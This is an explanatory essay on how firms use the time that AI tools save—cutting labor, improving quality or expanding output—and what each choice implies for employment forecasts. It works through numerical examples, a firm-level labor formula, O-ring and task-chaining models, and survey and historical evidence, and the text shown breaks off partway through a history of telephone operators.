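# Quality-augmenting and cost-cutting uses of AI in firms, and what each implies for labor forecasts

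## Three things a firm can do with the time AI saves

Artificial intelligence (AI) lets many people finish parts of their work faster, especially work with text, code or data. The effect on employment depends on how their employers use the time saved. A firm can pay for fewer hours of work, keep its staff and make a better product, or keep its staff and make more of the same product. Any forecast of how many jobs AI will eliminate rests on an assumption about this choice, whether or not the forecaster states it.

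Suppose a customer support department has 100 agents who each work 40 hours a week and together answer 10,000 tickets (customer requests), so the average ticket takes 24 minutes. The firm then gives the agents an AI tool that looks up the customer's history and drafts a reply, and the time per ticket falls by 30 percent, to 16.8 minutes.

The firm can now keep 70 agents, who answer the same 10,000 tickets as well as before. This is the *cost-cutting use* of AI: the same output at the same quality with less paid labor. Or it can keep all 100 agents and have them spend the spare 7.2 minutes per ticket on fuller answers, which is the *quality-augmenting use*: the same staff make each unit of output better. Or it can keep all 100 and have them answer about 14,300 tickets at the old standard, the *output-expanding use*. (Output rises by 43 percent and not by 30, because an agent who needs 0.7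 of the time per ticket gets through 1/0.7 as many.)

One identity keeps track of all this:

L = Q × h

Here L is employment in hours of work per week, Q is the number of units the firm produces, and h is *labor per unit*, the hours of human work each unit takes. Before the firm adopts the tool, 10,000 tickets at 0.4 hours each take 4,000 hours a week, the work of 100 agents.

| | Tickets per week (Q) | Minutes of work per ticket (h) | Agents (L) |
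|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 24 | 100 |
| Cost-cutting use | 10,000 | 16.8 | 70 |
| Quality-augmenting use | 10,000 | 24 | 100 |
| Output-expanding use | about 14,300 | 16.8 | 100 |

In the cost-cutting case h falls and L falls with it. In the output-expanding case h falls by just as much, but Q rises enough to make up for it. In the quality-augmenting case no term moves at all. The gain sits in the answers, which a plain count of tickets misses, so an outsider with only the ticket count and the payroll could not tell this department from one that never bought the tool. (A statistician who adjusted Q for quality would see output rise and labor per unit fall. The identity still holds, but "output" then means something else, and in what follows Q is always a plain count.)

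In the output-expanding case, the effect on employment depends on where the extra 4,300 tickets come from. If they come from customers the firm won because AI let it lower its prices, the added demand has kept 30 agents in work who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The number of such customers depends on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity sold when price falls by one percent. But if the firm was growing anyway and the tickets would have arrived regardless, it would have needed 143 agents without AI. It has 100, so AI has prevented 43 hires without causing any layoffs.

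*Labor per unit* and employment therefore need separate treatment. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating internal governance reviews, first works out the labor that a comparable workload requires and only then turns to actual employment, since an organization may spend the hours it frees on more projects. The paper also notes that h is hard to measure because a high success rate on routine cases does not show how much labor the remaining cases need. Suppose the AI in the support department did not speed up every ticket but resolved 3,000 of the 10,000 by itself, mostly password resets that used to take 12 minutes each. It would handle 30 percent of the tickets but save only 600 of the 4,000 hours, and the department would still need 85 agents.

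### What an exposure score measures

An *exposure score* estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In a widely used version, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a task counts as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it at the same quality.

The score describes how h could change and includes nothing about Q. It also holds quality fixed by definition, which is reasonable for rating tasks but means that only time savings count as gains. A tool that made support agents' answers far better but no faster would leave the task unexposed. The tool in the example would also leave it unexposed if raters judged ticket-answering as a single task, because a 30 percent time saving falls short of half, even though the firm could let 30 agents go.

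Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without separating effects that augment labor from effects that displace it, and they warn that technical feasibility guarantees neither higher productivity nor automation. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), a study of federal training programs, rejects AI exposure as its measure, partly because exposure scores don't distinguish between workers whom AI may displace and workers whom it may complement and make more valuable. According to the study, high exposure also seems to go with rising wages in many cases.

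How a model's abilities affect h in a given firm depends on many decisions. *Position* (2026), which urges machine learning researchers to predict labor effects, points to costs, available data, governance rules, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance, and whether the AI's output is good enough for whoever uses it next. Firms also rebuild teams around new bottlenecks, cutting support functions and adding people who check and integrate the AI's work. That can change the demand for labor even when the models' abilities, and so the scores, stay the same.

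### Automation and augmentation are a different question

Much of the literature sorts AI by whether it does a task in place of a person (*automation*) or helps a person do it (*augmentation*). *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) turns this into a five-level scale of human involvement, on which the two lowest levels suit automation and the upper three suit augmentation. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) applies the distinction to records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Where businesses had built Claude into their own software, 77 percent of the records showed automation and 12 percent showed augmentation. In the chat application, the split was nearly even.

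The 77 percent measures who does the task, not whether the firm is cutting costs. A firm that has Claude draft all its replies has automated drafting, and it may then dismiss agents or have them telephone the customers whose problems a written reply never fixes. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), an interview study of German companies, found the same choice within a single profession. Depending largely on corporate strategy, firms may use the technology to cut administrative jobs or to move the people in them into more complex or more personal work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) also divides automation by motive. Some firms automate to save money, others because AI can handle work that was previously hard to automate or possible only on a small scale, and others to take people out of dangerous jobs.

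Automating job interviews improved the quality of hiring in one field experiment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) covers 70,000 applicants for real customer service jobs, who were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI only conducted interviews, while human recruiters evaluated all of them and made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer. They were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to be in it after 30 days, according to *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an account from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI brought out more information relevant to hiring because its interviews were more consistent across applicants while still responding to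 each person.

The AI may have merely made weak applicants look good. The hires' productivity did not fall, which is some evidence against this, but it is the weakest part of the evidence. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, notes that the main estimates compare the 53,660 applications in the two directly assigned groups, whereas performance records exist for only a subset of the people hired. The experiment also covers only one recruiting firm and one kind of job. Still, it is a randomized comparison in which giving a task to a machine improved the product, and the result does not determine what an employer does with the time recruiters save.

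A firm can use AI to augment its workers and still cut staff. In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it was laying off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team using the company's own AI tools "can do more and do it better." The finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, gave a similar reason in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), saying that tools such as Goose, which Block built itself, had given its leaders confidence that smaller teams could handle large bodies of work. Both executives describe augmentation, in which people still do the work with AI's help.

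It is unclear how much of the cut AI explains. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. The shares rose more than 20 percent in early trading after the announcement, and a reaction like that gives executives a reason to credit AI with cuts they might have made anyway.

### Why direct evidence is scarce

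To learn which use firms choose, a researcher would ideally have L, Q, h and quality for each firm before and after it adopts AI. Payroll records give L. Company accounts give revenue, which combines quantity and price. Few people outside a firm see h, and the quality of a support answer or a legal memo often has no numerical measure. If employment holds steady at a firm that has bought AI, the firm may be improving its product, selling more of it, or not using the software.

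It would help to ask firms what they want AI for, but researchers have rarely done so. In *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), University of Oslo economist Castellacci reviewed 44 recent firm-level studies of AI and found that only four record the objective of its use. Only one of those four, a French study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, compares objectives, estimating separate effects for seven types of use. Castellacci blames the data more than the researchers. Patent records show only the firms that develop AI. Official surveys mostly cover adoption, and even those results depend on the wording. In the United States, 7 percent of firms report using AI to produce goods or services, while 17 percent report using it in any business function.

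Castellacci proposes a typology with three objectives. *Efficiency* covers automation, cost reduction and better internal decisions. *Market* covers customer-facing uses, including new channels, personalization and quality that customers can see. *Search* covers the use of AI in research and innovation. These categories only partly match the three uses of saved time. The cost-cutting use falls under efficiency, but so does a bank's more accurate risk scoring, which is a gain in quality. The output-expanding use has no category of its own, since a firm may increase sales through lower costs or a new service.

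Castellacci sorted two inventories of real AI applications and found efficiency well ahead in both, at 54 percent of 33 showcase projects selected by the World Economic Forum and about 72 percent of 1,140 uses in United States federal agencies. He had expected efficiency to lead because it is easier to demonstrate a return on cost savings than on higher sales or research. But he sorted the federal uses by whole subject area and put all of "Health and Medical" under efficiency. One of his examples of an efficiency application is a system that detects lesions during colonoscopies, which is meant to reduce the number missed. The 72 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often agencies use AI to spend less on labor. Private firms may well differ from agencies anyway, because they have customers to win.

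### Several uses at once

Castellacci criticizes the literature mainly for treating the firm as the unit of analysis, when a firm may run many AI applications with different purposes. A survey that records one answer per firm averages over them. Even a single application can both improve quality and save time. His opening example is the consultancy KPMG, which connected a commercial AI assistant to its own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. Fewer errors already make the product better, and the firm could use the saved time to employ fewer consultants, do more migrations or do them more carefully.

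The support department can also combine the three choices. If it lets ten agents go and takes on 1,000 more tickets a week, the remaining ninety have 3,600 hours for 11,000 tickets. That is about 19.6 minutes per ticket, nearly three minutes more than an answer of the old quality now takes. Employment falls by a tenth, output rises by a tenth and the answers get somewhat better.

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported in November on a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21 percent said they had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months. But 45 percent reported a hiring freeze, 39 percent were moving agents to other parts of the business, and 71 percent were moving them to different roles within customer service. These shares add up to far more than 100 percent, so many departments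 were doing several of these things at once. A hiring freeze also lowers L as people leave, though more slowly than a layoff, and a count of layoffs misses this decline.

In an earlier survey by Gartner (2025), 55 percent of 321 service leaders reported stable staffing while they handled more customers, which is close to the output-expanding use. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the 143 agents, because some of those departments would presumably have hired without AI. In Gartner's April survey (2026), 85 percent of leaders were widening their agents' responsibilities, and 31 percent had made or were planning layoffs because of AI, so at least 16 percent were in both groups. All these figures are managers' own reports to a company that sells them advice, and none measures whether customers got better answers.

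Some firms later reverse their cuts. If the support department had kept 60 agents instead of 70, each ticket would get 14.4 minutes when a proper answer takes 16.8, and customers would eventually notice. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* uses the term "quality-driven reversion" for cases in which a firm rolls back or redesigns its automation because service has become too poor. In the survey that Gibson reported, 7 percent of leaders had already rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11 percent planned to do so within 18 months.

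## What economic models predict for employment

The identity L = Q × h is true by definition, so it cannot predict employment by itself. A model must also specify how much AI lowers labor per unit (h) and how customers respond when the product becomes cheaper or better. For a small change at one firm, a short formula combines these effects. It uses standard parts from labor economics and does not come from any single paper.

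### A formula for one firm

If AI saves a fraction s of the time each unit takes, and the firm uses a share θ of the saved time to improve quality (the *quality share of saved time*), labor per unit falls by a fraction s(1 − θ).

The lower h makes each unit cheaper to produce. If labor accounts for a share κ of the cost, the cost falls by κs(1 − θ). The firm gives a share π of this saving to its customers as a lower price (the *pass-through*). With a demand elasticity of ε, sales rise by επκs(1 − θ). Customers also respond to quality, buying η percent more when quality, q, improves by one percent. Adding the fall in h to the two increases in Q gives:

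Δln L ≈ −s(1 − θ)(1 − επκ) + ηΔln q

Here Δln stands for a change in the natural logarithm, which for small changes is nearly the same as a percentage change.

Economists call the loss of hours, −s(1 − θ), the *displacement effect*, and the extra work from lower costs and higher sales the *productivity effect*. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI in an aging economy, treats the two as the standard channels through which automation affects labor. Neither effect includes the response to quality.

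Suppose AI saves a firm 10 percent of the time per unit (s = 0.10) and labor is 60 percent of its cost (κ = 0.6). If the firm puts the whole saving into lower costs (θ = 0), passes all of it on to customers (π = 1) and faces a demand elasticity of 0.5, its price falls by 6 percent, sales rise by 3 percent, and employment falls by about 7 percent. If the firm instead spends all the saved time on quality (θ = 1), its price doesn't change and each unit takes as many hours as before. If quality then rises by 10 percent and the elasticity of demand with respect to quality (η) is 0.5, sales and employment both rise by about 5 percent.

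Other values give other answers with the same tool:

| What the firm does with a 10 percent time saving (κ = 0.6) | ε | π | η | Quality gain | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts cost; demand responds weakly | 0.5 | 1 | – | 0 | −7% |
| Cuts cost; demand responds strongly | 3 | 1 | – | 0 | +8% |
| Cuts cost; demand responds strongly, but the firm keeps half the saving | 3 | 0.5 | – | 0 | −1% |
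| Splits the time between cost and quality | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5% | −1% |
| Spends all the time on quality; customers respond | – | – | 0.5 | 10% | +5% |
| Spends all the time on quality; customers don't notice | – | – | 0 | 10% | 0 |

### When cost-cutting adds jobs and quality does not

Cost-cutting raises employment when επκ is greater than 1. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on exposure scores, puts the threshold at an elasticity of 1. In its example, a firm has ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each can then make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. If customers buy far more calculators at the lower price, the firm hires.

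When AI reduces the labor needed per unit, employment grows if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, provided that labor is the only cost and customers receive the whole saving. Few firms meet both conditions. If labor is 60 percent of cost, the elasticity must be above about 1.7, or above 3.3 if the firm also keeps half the saving. Elasticity can also change over time. James Bessen found that demand for cotton cloth, steel and cars responded strongly to price at first, then weakly once buyers had as much as they wanted.

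The formula also leaves out the cost of the AI. If the tool costs half as much as the wages it saves, the price in the first case falls by 3 percent instead of 6, and employment falls by 8.5 percent instead of 7. If it costs as much as the wages it saves, the price doesn't fall at all and the firm needs 10 percent fewer hours. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation that displaces workers without raising productivity much "so-so" automation, a term mentioned in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. A barely adequate machine takes the same hours away but leaves customers with almost nothing extra to spend.

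Better quality doesn't add jobs when customers can't see it or have no reason to buy more. Better support answers, for example, don't lead customers to file more tickets. Better quality can even reduce the work. *The Production of Service* (2026), a study of workflow design, assumes that more time per job improves the result and requires more capacity but also reduces rework, so the net effect on workload is ambiguous. In the support department from the earlier example, suppose that 1,500 of the 10,000 weekly tickets come from customers writing in again because the first answer didn't help. If fuller answers prevent half of these, the department has 9,250 tickets to answer and needs about 93 agents instead of 100, even though it used none of the saved time to cut costs.

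Quality-augmenting use of AI is not always better for jobs than cost-cutting use. In the table, the firm with very elastic demand adds more jobs by cutting its price (8 percent) than the other firm does by improving its product (5 percent).

The formula is less accurate for large changes. For the support tool's 30 percent time saving, with the parameters of the first case, it predicts a 21 percent fall in employment, while the exact arithmetic gives about 23 percent. The formula also holds wages fixed and leaves out new kinds of work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes how innovation creates new tasks at which people have an advantage, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call *reinstatement*.

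### O-ring automation

The formula takes the time saving s as given. Forecasters often estimate s by rating each of a job's tasks separately and averaging the ratings, which assumes that automating one task doesn't change the others. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs where this assumption is false.

They build on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model a product needs many steps, and one bad step ruins the value of all the others. Gans and Goldfarb apply the idea to a single worker's job:

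1. The job has n tasks, and output equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together.
2. The worker has T hours to divide among the tasks. A task's quality equals the hours spent on it times a constant, a, for the worker's skill.
3. The firm can rent a machine for any task. The machine does the task at a fixed quality, m, and the worker no longer spends time on it.
4. The worker moves the freed hours to the tasks that remain.

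Suppose a worker has eight hours for a job with four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it (a = 1). Spending two hours on each task gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If machines take over two of the tasks at the same quality of 2, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. The whole gain comes from the worker's extra time on the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus* mechanism.

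The machines don't even have to match the worker. When machines take k of the n tasks, output rises as long as

m > (aT/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The first factor, aT/n, is the quality the worker used to achieve on each task, and the second is always below 1. In the example the threshold is 1, so machines half as good as the worker would leave output unchanged at 16, and better machines would raise it.

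Rating each task separately is incomplete because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. In the example, the first machine raises output by about 22, and a second, identical machine raises it by another 26.

Another prediction is that firms automate in jumps even if the technology improves smoothly, and may have to adopt several machines at once. Suppose each unit of output sells for $1 and a machine rents for $23. The firm would lose about $1 by renting one machine of quality 2 but earn $2 by renting two. If machines improved steadily from a low level, the firm would automate nothing at a quality of 1.96 and two tasks at 1.97.

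Labor income can rise when a firm automates part of a job, because the machines increase the value of the tasks still done by hand. In a job with four tasks, four machines of quality 2 would produce 16 without a worker. If a worker concentrates on two of the tasks and machines do the other two, output is 64, so the worker accounts for 48 of it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices, which add up task-level risks, overstate displacement when tasks complement one another.

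Whether that conclusion extends to the number of jobs depends on what the 64 consists of. A linear index would rate this job 50 percent exposed. If customers get the same number of products as before but four times as good, and will pay for the improvement, the firm keeps everyone and the index overstates the loss. If 64 instead means four times as many identical products, and customers want no more than they had, the firm needs only a quarter of its workers and the index understates the loss. The model explains why a worker becomes more productive and perhaps better paid, but employment still depends on ε and η.

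#### What the O-ring result assumes

The model gives the worker a fixed number of hours and moves all the freed hours to the remaining tasks, so it assumes the quality-augmenting use of AI at the level of the individual worker. If the employer instead sent the worker home at noon, the worker would spend two hours on each of the two remaining tasks, and output would be 16 for half the wages.

Extra attention also has to keep improving quality. If quality grew with the square root of hours, and machines again matched the worker, output would double instead of quadrupling. If a third hour on a task added nothing, output wouldn't rise at all. Extra hours may improve legal strategy, but an agent can quickly reach the best possible answer to a password reset request.

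The tasks in a job also have to be hard to separate. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* calls a bundle of tasks weak if a firm can separate one of them cheaply. AI then does that task, and the worker's role narrows. If separation is expensive, the bundle is strong and the worker continues to sell the whole service. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job. Travel agent employment is now more than 60 percent below its peak in the dot-com years, and the agents who remained moved upmarket.

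In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast episode about Kremer's paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin give O-ring logic a weight of around 80 percent for an individual worker but only 20 to 30 percent for the whole economy. These figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. An economy has many ways to make the same thing, each with a different weak link, and over time firms can redesign jobs to get around a bottleneck that no single worker could avoid.

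#### When no human bottleneck remains

The worker's gains in the example depend on a person doing at least one task better than the machine. Suppose machines keep improving and, for simplicity, cost nothing to rent. At quality 4, the firm gives them three tasks and the worker spends the whole day on the fourth, for an output of 4 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 512. Machines alone would produce 256, so the worker adds 256. This contribution rises to a peak of 432 at machine quality 6, then falls to zero at quality 8, because a machine then does the last task as well as a person who spends all eight hours on it.

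Along this path, rising pay does not mean a job is safe. A reader commenting on the essay with the calculator example said the message to white-collar workers is that they will become more and more valuable until suddenly they are not. Gans writes more cautiously that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is less predictable, because the worker's contribution may still be growing while the firm's alternative to employing that worker improves.

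*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a theoretical model of an economy close to full automation. In the model, total labor income and the number of jobs that people hold shrink at the same rate, so average income per remaining job need not collapse.

Jobs with few tasks reach full automation sooner. The essay on exposure scores gives an example in which automating a task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, a firm that automates the task must still pay the worker. If it is the last task, the firm also saves the wage. The essay therefore argues that long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, are at greater risk than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores.

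### Chains of tasks

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and finds that their order matters a great deal because of the time people spend checking AI's work. In the O-ring model, the order of tasks makes no difference.

A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and review the result. AI can also pass its output to the next AI step without review. A run of AI steps that ends in a single human review is an *AI chain*. For example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the three middle steps, with the data scientist reviewing only the report.

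A chain of AI steps requires fewer reviews but is more likely to fail. The person repeats the whole chain until every step works in the same attempt. If prompting the AI and reviewing the last step takes t minutes, and the AI gets the steps right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected time is t divided by the product of the probabilities.

Suppose each of the three middle steps takes 30 minutes by hand, and each attempt with AI takes 20 minutes of prompting and reviewing, whether it covers one step or all three. If the AI succeeds at a step 65 percent of the time, handing over a single step takes an average of 20/0.65, or almost 31 minutes, which is slightly longer than doing it by hand. Someone rating the steps one at a time would find none worth giving to the AI. But handing over all three as a chain takes an average of 20/0.65³, or about 73 minutes, compared with 90 by hand.

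No arrangement beats working by hand at a success rate of 57 percent, but at 90 percent the chain takes 27 minutes. Small improvements in AI may therefore save no time until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then save a lot at once. Demirer and colleagues connect these thresholds to the *productivity J-curve*, in which firms bear the costs of adopting and reorganizing before productivity improves.

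*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, predicts a similar pattern for a different reason. Doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks therefore adds little or no output, and automating the rest adds more.

Firms can also redesign jobs. In the chaining model, each worker needs all the skills their job's tasks require, and the firm pays for those skills every hour, even when they aren't being used. This favors narrow jobs, but handing work from one person to another takes time. In one of the paper's numerical examples with three tasks, three specialists are cheapest if handoffs take no time. When handoff time is included, the cheapest design has two workers, one of whom does two tasks. A good enough AI chain can replace several skilled specialists with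 one person, possibly less skilled, who oversees the AI and checks the outcome.

The paper combines task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, with exposure ratings and Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Steps done by AI tend to come in unbroken runs. Among jobs with the same share of exposed steps, AI does fewer of them when they are scattered through the job. When similar steps appear in different occupations, AI is more likely to do the step where it also does the neighboring steps. These findings fit the paper's economic model, but a language model supplied the order of steps in each occupation, and none of the three tests measures employment. The tests support the claim that counting exposed tasks is a poor guide to where firms use AI. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of exposure measures, concludes from this work that scores which treat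 tasks as independent will systematically misidentify which jobs are at risk.

### Which use a firm should choose

These models also have implications for θ, which the formula takes as given, because a firm chooses the more profitable use of AI. Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 and costs of $80, of which labor is $48. If AI saves 10 percent of its labor, the firm gains $4.80 as long as it holds its price. If the staff instead use that time to raise quality by 10 percent, sales rise by 5 percent when η = 0.5, which earns the firm $1 at a margin of 20 cents on the dollar. The firm therefore cuts costs.

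A second firm has the same revenue but costs of only $40, of which labor is $24. Cutting labor by 10 percent saves $2.40, while 5 percent more sales bring in $3, so this firm improves its product. The two firms have the same customers and technology and differ only in how much each extra sale is worth.

The firm's choice therefore depends largely on whether customers can see quality. If they can't, demand barely responds to it (η is close to zero), and the firm gains more by using the saved time to cut costs, however good the improvement in quality would be. This is true of a support department whose customers have already paid for the product, unless bad service makes them leave. If demand responds strongly to price, the firm tends to use the saved time to produce more, because it can sell the extra units with only a small price cut.

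*Spare demand* has a similar effect without any price cut. If a clinic has a waiting list, it can use the time AI saves to see more patients at the current fee. Output rises, and employment stays the same until the list runs out.

The cost of reorganizing can delay job cuts. Demirer and colleagues distinguish a short run, in which jobs and wages are fixed and AI only speeds up work inside each job, from a long run, in which the firm can redraw the jobs. If AI saves each of 100 people 45 minutes a day in scattered moments, the total equals the hours of about nine people, but the firm can't dismiss nine people without moving work between the others. Until it does, the time goes into better work, more work or longer breaks. So a firm may look quality-augmenting for a few years only because it hasn't reorganized yet. This inference goes beyond the paper, whose firms only minimize cost and can't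 choose to make a better product.

Competition can push firms toward using AI to improve quality or to cut costs. Customers with alternatives react more strongly to both price and quality, which raises each firm's price elasticity of demand (ε) and quality elasticity of demand (η). But competition also lowers profit margins, so an extra sale is worth less relative to a saved wage. Where customers can easily compare prices but not quality, competition should favor cost-cutting.

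Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find a further reason for competitive firms to cut labor. When a firm replaces workers, those workers spend less, and all firms in the sector lose some sales. In the paper's illustrative values, scaled to a worker's pay of $100, AI does the same work for $30, so the firm saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income and spends half of any income in this sector, so the sector loses $35 in sales. A monopolist bears all of that loss, while each firm bears $17.50 in a market of two and only $3.50 in a market of ten. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so firms stop when the difficulty outweighs the gain. In a market with very many firms, they automate twice as many tasks as they would if they decided together.

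Every firm can foresee this, but each still earns more by automating, whatever the others do. The basic version of the model assumes that each automated task removes one worker and leaves output and quality unchanged, so θ is zero. The result therefore shows how far competition pushes cost-cutting when it is the only option, but offers little evidence on whether firms would prefer to compete on quality.

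### Why results at firms need not add up

A firm that adopts AI can grow by taking sales from its competitors, which then lose jobs. Economists call this *business stealing*, and it can make AI appear to create jobs in a market that is losing them.

Suppose two firms each employ 100 people and sell 100 units. Firm A adopts the tool from the first case, which reduces its labor per unit by 10 percent, and lowers its price by 6 percent. Customers switch easily between the two firms, so A faces an elasticity of 3 and its sales rise to 118. It needs 0.9 workers per unit, or about 106 people. Demand in the market as a whole is less responsive, with an elasticity of 0.5, so the 3 percent fall in the average price raises total sales by only 1.5 percent, to 203. The other 15 of A's 18 additional sales come from B, which now sells 85 units with 85 people.

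A researcher comparing the two firms would find that the adopter grew by 6 percent while the other firm shrank by 15 percent. Total employment, however, has fallen from 200 to 191. When B adopts the tool too, prices are equal again and A loses its advantage. The market then buys 206 units, which take about 185 people to produce. Employment is about 7 percent below the original 200, which is the loss the formula gives for a market elasticity of 0.5.

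The same thing happens with quality. If A's better product attracts B's customers, A hires and B lays people off, but once B's product improves too, both may be back where they started. Better quality adds jobs in a market only to the extent that customers buy more in total. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a similar result in an extension of their model that lets AI raise output. Each firm expects to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, but these gains cancel out when all of them automate more.

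Firm-level results can also understate job gains. Customers who pay less for one product have money left for others, and the firms that sell those products may hire. New tasks may appear at companies that no study of adopters includes. The payrolls of the firms being compared don't reflect either effect, or the spending that other firms lose when workers are displaced, so comparing firms doesn't reveal the net effect on the economy. A forecast for a whole industry needs estimates of how demand for the industry's output responds to price and quality, which is usually weaker than the response for a single firm.

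## What earlier technologies did to employment

The formula for one firm does not specify how strongly customers respond to price and quality, or which use of a new technology firms prefer. Earlier machines offer evidence on both. In cotton, steel, cars, telephone exchanges and bank branches, machines mainly reduced the labor needed for an existing product or service. Finnish manufacturers, Canadian robot buyers and American valve makers mostly bought machines to make better or different products.

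### Cotton, steel and cars

The American broadwoven textile industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958, and the primary steel industry over 500,000. By 2011, textiles employed 16,000 and steel 100,000. Bessen (2019) finds in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that both industries had been raising output per hour since the nineteenth century, and that they spent more decades adding workers than losing them. Employment in car manufacturing rose and fell in the same way, peaking nearly a century after employment in cotton textiles.

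During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so total hours worked roughly tripled. Power looms removed 98 percent of the labor of weaving a yard, yet the number of factory weaving jobs increased, as Bessen (2015) points out in *Toil and Technology*.

In the early nineteenth century, people had a large unmet need for cloth. The average adult had one set of clothing, according to Bessen's *Automation and jobs*, and families made much of their cloth at home, which was slow. As cloth became cheaper, people bought more clothes, and later draperies and upholstery. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts increased sales only slightly.

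Bessen models demand for cloth by assuming that people buy it for every use worth more to them than the price. When cloth is expensive, they buy it only for the most valuable uses, and a lower price adds many new ones. When cloth is already cheap, few uses remain to add. Because labor is the only cost in the model and buyers receive all the savings from higher productivity, employment stops growing and starts to fall when the price elasticity of demand drops below 1.

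A numerical version makes the turning point visible. Suppose the wage is $1 an hour, so that a yard's price in dollars equals the hours of labor in it, and suppose demand follows an exponential curve, one of the common shapes for which Bessen proves the result. (With price p, people buy a fraction e^−p of the most they would ever want, and the elasticity happens to equal p.)

| Price, and hours of labor per yard | Cloth bought, as a share of the maximum | Demand elasticity | Employment (peak = 100) |
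|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 3 | 41 |
| 2 | 14% | 2 | 74 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.5 | 82 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 0.25 | 53 |

In every row, the technology reduces the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, but employment more than doubles and then nearly halves.

Bessen's rough estimates show the elasticity of demand falling from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. The speed of automation can't explain why employment rose and then fell, because productivity in textiles and steel grew about as fast in both periods.

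The model fits more than a century of consumption data very closely, but this is limited evidence for it, since a flexible curve will usually fit series that move steadily in one direction for so long. Trade also makes the later years harder to interpret. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) attributes 71 percent of the textile jobs and 80 percent of the steel jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 to productivity growing faster than demand. For textile jobs lost after 1995, the share is only 35 percent, because the mills lost customers to imported clothing.

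He also used more recent data to test whether computers cost more jobs in manufacturing, as they should have if its markets are closer to saturation than others. From 1984 to 2007, heavier computer use was associated with employment growth about 1 percent a year faster outside manufacturing, and with losses of about 3 percent a year inside it. When he allowed each industry its own underlying trend, both effects turned negative, but the gap between them remained. The gap supports the idea that demand matters, but the evidence that computers added jobs anywhere is weak.

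These industries are the best-documented example of cost-cutting that created jobs, but better products may account for part of the growth. Bessen counts yards, tons and vehicles without adjusting for quality, so a car from 2007 counts the same as a car from 1910. His method can't distinguish buyers who came for a lower price from those who came for a better car.

### Telephone operators

Higher demand could add jobs in cotton because people still had to tend the looms. In local telephone service, machines took over the operator's whole task, so extra calls needed no extra operators.

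Operators connected early telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch that let callers make the connection themselves by turning a dial. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and converted its last exchange to dial, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

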